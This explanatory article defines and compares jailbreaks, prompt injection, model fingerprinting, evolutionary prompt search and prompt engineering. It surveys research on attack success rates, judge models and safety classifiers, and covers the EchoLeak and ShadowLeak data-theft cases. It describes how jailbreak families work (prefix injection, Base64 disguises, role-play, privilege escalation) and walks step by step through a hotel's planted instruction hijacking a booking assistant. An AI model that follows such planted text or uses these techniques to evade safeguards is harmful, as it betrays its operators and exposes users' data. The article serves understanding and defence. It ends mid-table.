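# Jailbreaks, prompt injection, model fingerprinting, evolutionary attack search and prompt engineering: how they differ

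## The five categories and the questions that separate them

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. People use carefully worded prompts for several different purposes. A *jailbreak* is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training, or its provider's other safeguards, should refuse. *Prompt injection* is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model fails to keep instructions and data apart. *Fingerprinting* means using a model's responses or internals to identify it. *Evolutionary search* improves a population of candidate prompts over many rounds by scoring them, keeping the best, and recombining and mutating those. *Prompt engineering* means wording a prompt to get better results from a model within what its provider and the application's operator allow.

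The vocabulary for these topics is inconsistent. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) drew on 932 papers about attacks on language models and found one well-known method under 29 different names. The first step in sorting out the terms is to look at what a model reads.

### One stream of text

An application sends its model several kinds of text together. The developer's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, come first, followed by the user's message. Data from outside may come next, such as a web page, an uploaded file, or the result of a tool (a program the model can call to search for something or book it). Together, these make up the model's *context*, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, for system prompt, user message and data.

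The model has no separate compartments corresponding to the three letters. Software turns the whole context into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model as one sequence. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a developer can send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

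Providers use special tags to mark which parts of the sequence come from the user, from a tool, or from the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much those tags matter. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity, which tags surrounded a passage. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text.

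The style of the writing outweighed the label. This result comes from one conversation with one model, though the team found the same pattern with other roles and models. Confusion about who is speaking also seems to matter for behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion, and 70% when it measured the most.

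### Which text should win

After its first round of training, a model will continue any text. Providers then train it on conversations so that it answers as an assistant, and add *safety training*, which teaches it to refuse certain requests regardless of the application it runs in. They also train it to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rulebook for the company's models, has one of the most explicit rankings of instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Text with no authority of its own ranks last, including web pages, tool results, attached files and anything in quotation marks. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so the developer's standing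 instructions, which researchers usually call the system prompt, belong to the developer level. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the difference between a hard rule and a default with two requests. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, while a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse.

Anthropic has a similar scheme for its Claude models. It calls the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its platform, and users.

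Ranking instructions by source doesn't fully settle what counts as an instruction, because the same words can be an order in one setting and information in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example in which the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, an email requesting those details is just something to report. In a different context, the same email is a directive to send them, which conflicts with the system prompt. A model also can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in data. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, and OpenAI's rulebook allows for this kind of delegated authority.

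The ranking is also learned, so models don't follow it reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it as brittle, citing recent evaluations of commercial models in which lower-ranking requests overrode higher-ranking ones. OpenAI states in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### A hotel-booking assistant

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a model it rents from a provider. In the system prompt, the company tells the assistant to stick to travel, stay within the customer's budget and keep its instructions confidential. The assistant can open hotel web pages and make reservations.

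A customer coaxes a travel site's chatbot, message by message, into explaining how to build a weapon. This is a jailbreak because the provider trained the model to refuse that request everywhere.

Another customer asks for a cheap room near the station. One hotel has put a line on its web page telling AI assistants to recommend it whatever the budget, and the assistant reads the page and follows the instruction. Nobody has asked for anything dangerous, and safety training has no bearing on which hotel comes first. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the hotel planted the text in data that the model would later read. If a customer had typed in text that made the assistant ignore its booking rules, that would be *direct* injection.

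A competitor wants to know whose model the travel company is renting, so it sends the assistant odd questions and compares the answers with those of models it already knows. This is fingerprinting, and it can happen even when the assistant answers every question politely and correctly.

Someone who can't find wording that works can write a program to look for it. The program tries a batch of candidate texts on the assistant, scores the results, and creates the next batch by varying the best ones. The scoring rule is called the *fitness function*. The search produces jailbreaks if this function rewards forbidden content, and fingerprinting questions if it rewards answers that tell models apart. Searching blindly would be hopeless because, by Damianakis and Psounis's estimate, there are around 10^250 possible texts of just 50 tokens.

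The travel company's own developer notices that the assistant often doesn't ask for check-in dates, and uses prompt engineering to fix this, rewording the system prompt until the assistant asks for them.

### Five questions

Five questions separate the categories: what the person wants, whose rule the text breaks, where the text enters, how the person found it, and whether the provider and operator permit the use. The last column of the table gives each category's defining feature.

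| Category | What does the person want? | Whose rule does it break? | Where does the text enter? | How did the person find it? | Do provider and operator permit it? | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Content the model should refuse | The provider's | Usually the user's message, sometimes outside data | By any method | No, outside agreed testing | The goal |
| Prompt injection | Anything that the application's or user's instructions stand in the way of | The developer's or the user's | The user's message (direct) or outside data (indirect) | By any method | No, outside agreed testing | How it works |
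| Fingerprinting | To know which model is answering | Often nobody's | Usually the user's message; none needed when someone inspects the internals | By any method | It depends on who asks and on the terms of use | The information sought |
| Evolutionary search | Whatever the fitness function rewards | Depends on the aim | Anywhere | By breeding candidates | Depends on the aim | How the person found the prompt |
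| Prompt engineering | Better results | Nobody's | The system prompt or the user's message | By any method, programs included | Yes | Permission |

The last column has a different kind of answer in every row, so the five categories are defined by different kinds of properties. An attack can therefore belong to more than one category.

Injection fits the five questions least well, since none of them covers how a text achieves its effect. The closest is the question of whose rule the text breaks. But Damianakis and Psounis add a condition that, however the text reads, it is an injection only if there is an instruction from the application or its user for it to override. On their account, tricking a translation tool into writing code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model with no system prompt can be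 a jailbreak without being an injection. Other researchers classify these attacks differently. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), for example, treats both as failures of the ranking of instructions.

An attack can also fall under three or four categories at once. Suppose an attacker fingerprints the hotel assistant, sets up a copy of the same model at home, and uses evolutionary search to develop a text that works against the copy. The attacker then plants that text on a hotel's web page. When the assistant reads the page, the text makes it show customers content that its safety training should have blocked, so the attack is both an indirect prompt injection and a jailbreak. Large taxonomies allow for at least some of this overlap. Iyer and colleagues, for instance, classify the methods for generating attacks separately from the types of attack.

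Permission plays no part in what a jailbreak is, so a security firm that the travel company hires to jailbreak its assistant is still jailbreaking it. Prompt engineering does require permission, but permission isn't enough. The hired firm has permission, yet it isn't doing prompt engineering because it is looking for failures rather than better answers.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds an attack text depends heavily on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, they can read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. With *black-box* access, they see only the model's answers, as every customer of the hotel assistant does.

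Two well-known methods show the difference. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a string of tokens to a request and swaps them one after another to raise the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing, which requires white-box access. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's replies, so it can work from those replies alone. The distinction is not strict, because an attacker can develop a text on a model with open weights and then try it on a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack.

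### How researchers count success

Most of the numbers in this field are *attack success rates*, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test goals that the attacker eventually reaches. If a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests 50 times on the hotel assistant, and each request gets through exactly once, the success rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by goals.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far this can mislead. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. The 392 comes from an earlier study, which gave its own method 392 tries at each request and GCG one, and reported 89% success for its method against 31% for GCG.

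They also ran their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, on a setting that makes its word choice more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%, though the answers were judged somewhat differently. Some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which inflates both figures. Even so, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat sending the plain request 50 times, and studies often don't check whether it does.

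Someone or something must also decide whether each answer counts as a success. With thousands of answers to mark, researchers usually hand the job to a *judge model*, and its mistakes feed straight into the result. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

reported rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

A judge's errors alone can make one system look safer than another, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, attacks might succeed half the time on each of two systems, with a judge that classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the reported rate is 46%.

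Studies have reached different conclusions about how accurate the judges are. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses, and GPT-4 as judge agreed with their majority view 88% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, and found that four widely used judge models were on average only slightly better than chance. That figure is lower partly because people labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result still matters because reported success rates are based on flagged answers.

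The same team found that some attacks benefit from the errors more than others. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful, so the judge has up to 10,000 chances to wrongly rate an answer as harmful. An evolutionary search that uses a judge model as its fitness function runs a similar risk, since it can produce texts that score well without getting anything harmful out of the target model.

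## Jailbreaks: making a model break its own safety rules

Safety training changes how a model responds to a forbidden request but leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Someone attempting a jailbreak therefore only needs to find a version of the request that the model will answer.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later researchers have kept building on this explanation.

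### Why a trained refusal can fail

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These goals don't conflict in most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text.

The simplest case is prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with a particular phrase of cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal then becomes unlikely, since text that begins with enthusiastic agreement rarely goes on to refuse. To check that the phrase mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. A related technique, refusal suppression, forbids the model from using its usual refusal wording.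 When the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies, the model produced no forbidden answers.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of text than the one a model learns language from. The model can therefore understand forms of text in which it was never trained to refuse requests. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 during their first round of training, but the safety examples probably contained little or none of it, so the model decoded the request and answered it.

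They tested attacks based on the two causes against the leading safety-trained models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 they had adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

Those numbers are out of date, but the argument is still relevant. Wei and colleagues expected that making models larger would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. Larger size could make mismatched generalisation worse, since a more capable model understands requests disguised in more ways. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

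The two causes remain a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for particular failures are still poorly understood, and tries to refine the account by examining which domains of language each training stage covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explores mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. The idea is that the combination may fall outside what the model's safety training prepared it for.

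### Seven families of technique

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families by how they work. It links two families directly to Wei's causes. The causes given for the other five are inferences, some firmer than others.

Goal-conflict attacks rely only on competing objectives. They include prefix injection, refusal suppression, and prompts that pair a harmful task with a legitimate one or tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

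Encoding and obfuscation attacks change how a request looks while keeping its meaning. The attacker might use misspellings, a cipher, a language with little training data, or a file format that hides the request among other text. These attacks exploit mismatched generalisation, and they fail if the model can't understand the disguised request.

In an impersonation attack, the attacker asks the model to play a character who has no rules, or puts the request inside a story, a game or a supposed research project. The best-known example is a role-play prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which Wei and colleagues attribute to competing objectives. The prompt gives the model many instructions about how to play the part, and the model would break them by refusing.

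Privilege escalation means telling the model that it is running in developer mode, that the user is an administrator, or that someone has already removed its restrictions. This probably exploits competing objectives too, because models learn to defer to sources with more authority and can't verify who is speaking.

In persuasion attacks, the attacker argues, flatters, invents an expert's approval, claims an emergency or just keeps asking. Giarrusso and colleagues attribute the effect to patterns of social influence that models learn from human conversations in their training data. A good reason for helping strengthens the model's tendency to help, so these attacks are most naturally classed as competing objectives.

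Cognitive overload attacks hide a harmful request among unrelated tasks, rewrite it as a maths problem, or split it into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Wei and colleagues classify the use of a string of distracting instructions as mismatched generalisation, because a model can follow such a prompt even though its safety training contained nothing like it.

Data poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data, but Giarrusso and colleagues use the term for tampering with the conversation. An attacker can start with innocent questions and escalate over several turns, or fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. These attacks may work partly because a model's initial training rewards it for continuing established patterns, and partly because its safety training may include few conversations of this kind.

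To see how the families perform, the team had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack a small Italian-English model in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and 185 of them were successful attacks.

| Family | Probable main cause | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Both | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Competing objectives | 15.1% |
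| Persuasion | Competing objectives | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Mismatched generalisation | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Competing objectives | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Competing objectives | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Mismatched generalisation | 9.4% |
| No technique | None | 6.4% |

These figures don't reliably rank the techniques, because the differences are small, the students chose which techniques to try, and a conversation that mixed several techniques counts in several rows. Mixing was common and sometimes effective. For example, prefix injection worked in 31% of the conversations that combined it with another technique. Three of the nine tasks had nothing to do with safety training. In those, students had to get round an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, extract a hidden word from it, or extract parts of the prompt, which makes the tasks direct prompt injections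 under the definitions used here. Students got round the arbitrary rule 48% of the time, which pushed up the overall results.

### What a success rate depends on

A different model or set of requests could have completely reordered the table. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies and concluded that a success rate depends on more than the attack. They write each result as ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩, for the target model, the attack, any defence, the sample of requests and the judge, and they count the settings of each as part of the result. They then ran 20 attacks on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests.

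A low average success rate across attacks can hide a model's weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in only 4.7% of cases on average across 16 black-box attacks, but in 41.8% under one that finds its prompts by automated search. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 55.2% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 24.8% on average under attack. This was partly because some attacks turned the requests into code, reversed text or pictures made of characters, which the model couldn't understand. Its lower rate under attack therefore doesn't show that it is safer.

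Success rates also vary with the attacker's access to the model, but more access doesn't guarantee a more successful attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 39.4% of the time under the black-box attacks and 55.0% under four attacks that require access to the model's internals. Qwen3-8B gave them 44.0% of the time under the black-box attacks and 30.7% under the other four.

An attack's success can depend as much on its configuration as on its method. One attack uses a second language model, the assistant, to write part of its prompt. Against the same target, it succeeded on 27% of the requests with one assistant and 61% with another. The assistant with the higher success rate was an old chatbot with little training to refuse, and it never refused to help with the attack. Two assistants that were more capable refused on 12% and 14% of the requests.

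The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose half of their requests from those that models often answer without any attack, and half from those that models rarely answer. A study that used only the easy half would probably report much higher success for the same methods.

The judge produced the largest difference. HarmBench, a widely used judge, reads an answer together with a description of the harmful behaviour to look for. Hong and colleagues used it to judge the same saved answers twice, with different descriptions. HarmBench marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on the assistant model, when the description was the attacker's full prompt, and 3% to 18% when it was the original plain request.

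Even two judges that run on the same language model can disagree badly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini had given to 11 kinds of jailbreak, leaving out obvious refusals. They labelled an answer as a success if the model had understood the malicious request and answered it completely. Their published accuracy figures imply the following counts:

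- By the human labels, 73 of the 330 answers were successes, a rate of 22%.
- A judge using HarmBench's written instructions flagged 112, a rate of 34%, and was right about 59 of them.
- A judge using the instructions from another benchmark, JailbreakRadar, flagged 305, a rate of 92%, and was right about 72.

Both judges used GPT-4o mini, so only the marking instructions differed. The JailbreakRadar judge missed just one real success, but it tended to count any answer that sounded willing as a success, even if the answer contained nothing useful. A researcher relying on this judge would conclude that these attacks almost always work, although they usually fail according to the human labels.

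A judge can also mistake a harmful answer for a safe one if it looks only for refusal phrases. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of answers that a panel of five judge models had unanimously rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of those then supplied what the attacker had asked for.

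### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do, which depends partly on its breadth. A *universal* jailbreak uses one technique to unlock many different forbidden requests, while a *narrow* one works on a single request or a few closely related ones. If a customer gets the hotel assistant to explain one weapon and the trick works only for that question, the jailbreak is narrow. If the same wording also produces malware and fraud schemes, it is much closer to universal. Breadth is separate from transfer, which is whether a jailbreak also works on other models.

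In mid-2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Breadth matters because an attacker can reuse a broad technique against many targets. It matters more when an attack has several steps, since a narrow technique might help with one step while the model refuses the rest.

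A broad jailbreak isn't necessarily severe. If the answers add nothing to what an attacker could already do, Anthropic gives the jailbreak the lowest rating on its scale, regardless of any other factor. Its example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same result would rate zero today because every security scanner detects it.

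A narrow jailbreak can also be dangerous. Anthropic allows itself to raise a jailbreak's rating, but never to lower it, if a single answer is harmful enough by itself, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak's breadth therefore doesn't settle how severe it is. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic called the technique "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described its exact severity as contested.

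### Refusal training and separate classifiers

Refusal training, one of the two main safeguards providers use against jailbreaks, works inside the model. The same network therefore has to help with some requests and refuse others, which creates competing objectives.

A *safety classifier* is a separate system that checks text for forbidden content. In the hotel example, an input classifier would read the customer's message and an output classifier would read the assistant's reply. Either could block the exchange even if the model itself would have answered.

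Separating the classifier from the assistant deals with some of the problem. A classifier labels text, so an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase may not affect it the way it affects the assistant. An output classifier may also recognise a harmful answer even if the question was well disguised. Mismatched generalisation is still a danger, because an answer may get through if the assistant can write it in a code that the classifier can't read. Wei and colleagues had this situation in mind when they asked for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model.

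Classifiers can also block too much. Hong and colleagues tested a crude output filter that looks for refusals and a list of banned phrases. On the black-box models, it cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%. But it also reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, which left the system barely usable.

More advanced classifiers face a milder version of the same trade-off. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. For Fable 5, it aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which both defenders and attackers need. It would prefer to allow most low-risk dual uses and all benign ones, but it blocks some of them as a "safety margin" in case a dangerous request resembles a safe one. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than earlier models. Anthropic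 again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cyber tasks, but it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

Anthropic's main research programme on such systems is called Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules, or constitution, used to generate their training examples. The company published an update in January 2026. In June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was still reporting no universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable. This is a meaningful result against the broadest attacks, but it does not rule out narrower ones.

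Both companies add other safeguards to these two. Anthropic restricts access to some capabilities and monitors use after the fact. OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with later detection of misuse, and since GPT-5.6 some of its classifiers have checked the model's internal activity as well as its text for cyber abuse.

### Results for frontier models

Published results for recent models show improvement, though they measure different things. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, the document describing its safety tests, that the improvement also holds over longer sequences of actions. These results cover only cybersecurity, and even when the model fails to refuse, an attacker might not get a useful answer past the classifiers.

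Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of Anthropic's proposed scale, so this finding doesn't rule out jailbreaks of high or medium severity.

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models from outside, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from privacy to cybercrime. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. An attack counted as a success only if an automatic scorer flagged the answer and at least four of five judge models agreed that it was harmful. This guards against the kind of disagreement that Huang and colleagues found, where individual judges confirmed anywhere from 20% to 66.5% of the flagged answers.

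| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, which keeps revising the prompt | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite, where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

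The first row gives the share of attempts, with six disguises for each request. The next two rows give the share of requests, since each request got one rewrite and one complete search. The last two rows leave out cases where the model returned nothing.

The fixed disguises hardly worked, which suggests that developers have closed many of the familiar gaps caused by mismatched generalisation. That progress is recent and may not extend to unfamiliar disguises. In tests by Hong and colleagues, an attack that hides the request in a custom code succeeded 68% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 and 94% on GPT-4.1. In Franco's tests, the attacks that still worked mostly gave a harmful request a plausible professional or educational purpose. Most of the searches' successes came in the first one or two steps.

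When Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 replied to the attack prompts, tree search jailbroke them about equally often. Fable 5 looks much more resistant to tree search when unanswered prompts are included, but it replied to only 56% of the attack prompts overall, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 (last row). Against persuasion, Fable 5 keeps its large advantage even among the prompts it answered.

Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both attacks, though it nearly halved the success of tree search on child-safety requests. Part of the overall decline could be due to the newer attacker model Franco used against Fable 5.1, and he considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is even less reliable. Fable 5.1 ranks as the weakest of the three models when at least three judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 is the weakest when one or two are enough.

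The real rates could be higher than these, because the panel saw only answers that the automatic scorer had flagged and so couldn't recover any successes the scorer missed. They could also be lower, because Franco did not model the filters and monitoring around a deployed model, which would stop some of the attacks that succeeded here.

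## Prompt injection: text that takes over an application's instructions

Safety training protects the provider's rules much more than the rules of a particular application, because the actions an attacker requests through prompt injection are often harmless in themselves. Recommending a hotel, opening a web page and sending an email are all part of an assistant's job, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still do these things on an attacker's instructions.

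### A name borrowed from databases

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted results from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Goodside had asked it to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a mocking phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again when the request warned that the passage might contain tricks.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He argued that the flaw mattered because developers were building products that added users' text to the end of a prewritten prompt. A recruitment company soon launched a Twitter bot that worked this way, and people got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

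Willison later credited a Twitter user with coining the term on 13 May 2022. A company called Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI ten days earlier, as it recounts in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as their username, the visitor can type something that ends the command and starts a new one, such as one that deletes a table. The standard fix, called a parameterised query, is to send the username separately from the command.

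Willison initially hoped for a similar fix, with separate inputs for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had these, but attackers could still inject instructions through the data. By April 2023, he thought the fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

The analogy fails here because a model, unlike a database engine, reads everything as one sequence of tokens. David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage. SQL injection became rare after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. He warns that prompt injection could cause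 a similar wave of breaches, and that there is a good chance no equivalent fix will ever arrive.

### The formal definition

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis formally defined prompt injection as part of PIAtlas, their taxonomy of these attacks. They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message and d is the data. The attacker writes a text x of k tokens from the model's vocabulary V and places it in u for a direct injection or in one piece of d for an indirect one. They write the altered context as T(C, x).

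The model reads this context and produces a response R. A judge then decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the application's policy or the user's original intent. The attacker is looking for the text that makes this most likely:

maximise over all x in V^k: Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is drawn from LLM(T(C, x)).

The formula uses a probability because a model's output is partly random, so the same text can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

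Under the judge's condition, a third party can get what it wants from an application without a prompt injection taking place. For example, if a hotel's page truthfully states that its rooms are cheap, and the booking assistant recommends it to a customer who wants a cheap room, the hotel benefits, but the assistant has still followed its instructions and served the customer.

### One indirect injection, step by step

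The dishonest hotel from the earlier example fits the definition as follows:

1. The hotel adds a line to its web page, x, telling AI assistants to recommend it whatever the budget. It might hide the line from human visitors.
2. A customer asks the assistant for a room near the station for under £80. This is u, and it's entirely innocent.
3. The model, following the travel company's system prompt s, calls a tool that opens hotel pages.
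4. The tool returns the hotel's page, and the application adds it to the context as part of d, with a tag marking it as a tool result.
5. The model produces its next tokens from the whole context. It should treat the hotel's line as a fact about the page, but it follows the line as an instruction.
6. The assistant recommends a £200 room, or books it.

The hotel never had access to the assistant, and the customer never saw the page, so neither the customer nor the travel company had an obvious reason to suspect anything. A filter could have caught the line at step 4, and a better-trained model could have ignored it at step 5. A price check in ordinary code could have blocked the booking at step 6, regardless of what the model had read.

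Such text is already on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement showing a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security built the attack.

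The attack used an email that anyone outside the company could have sent. Its instructions got past Microsoft's injection classifier because they read as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. The email was long and covered many routine office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when an employee asked about any of them.

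When an employee did ask, Copilot read the email along with the company's own material. Following the planted instructions, it put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers also had to get round a filter on outside links and a list of approved image sites.

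Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked this way, including earlier chats and any documents it had fetched. The attack used Copilot's ordinary functions of finding documents and writing an answer, and didn't require it to produce content that its safety training forbids.

In *EchoLeak* (2025), Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case of a prompt injection being used to steal data from a production AI system. The theft was a demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Aim's researchers found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

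The same analysis describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with hidden instructions could make the research agent search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no public evidence that anyone had used it against real victims.

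Ravia thinks defenders should look for what he calls a scope violation, where text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data. This could be easier to recognise than suspicious wording, since the message used in EchoLeak read like an ordinary office email.

### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis argue that attacks use only a few underlying methods, though their wording can vary endlessly. PIAtlas classifies injections by *construction*, meaning how the text is built, rather than by what the attacker wants the model to do, how the text reaches the model or how the attacker found it.

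They derived the classes by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text could change the model's response. They describe the model as making six decisions: what the text says, who it comes from, how it ranks against other instructions, whether there is a good reason to comply, what situation the request belongs to, and what form the answer should take. A different part of the text influences each decision, and each part defines one class. The last column below applies the classes to the hotel's page.

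| Class | What the attacker changes | Why it can work | What the hotel might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Models learn to follow instructions and separate them only weakly from data | Order assistants to ignore the budget |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Models learn to trust the format of a conversation | Make the order look like a message from the travel company's system |
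| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Filters and training examples mostly cover plain text | Write the order in code or another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Models learn to be helpful and pick up human responses to pressure | Claim that the tourist board requires the recommendation |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A model's behaviour depends partly on the role it is playing | Tell the assistant that it is in a simulation where prices don't matter |
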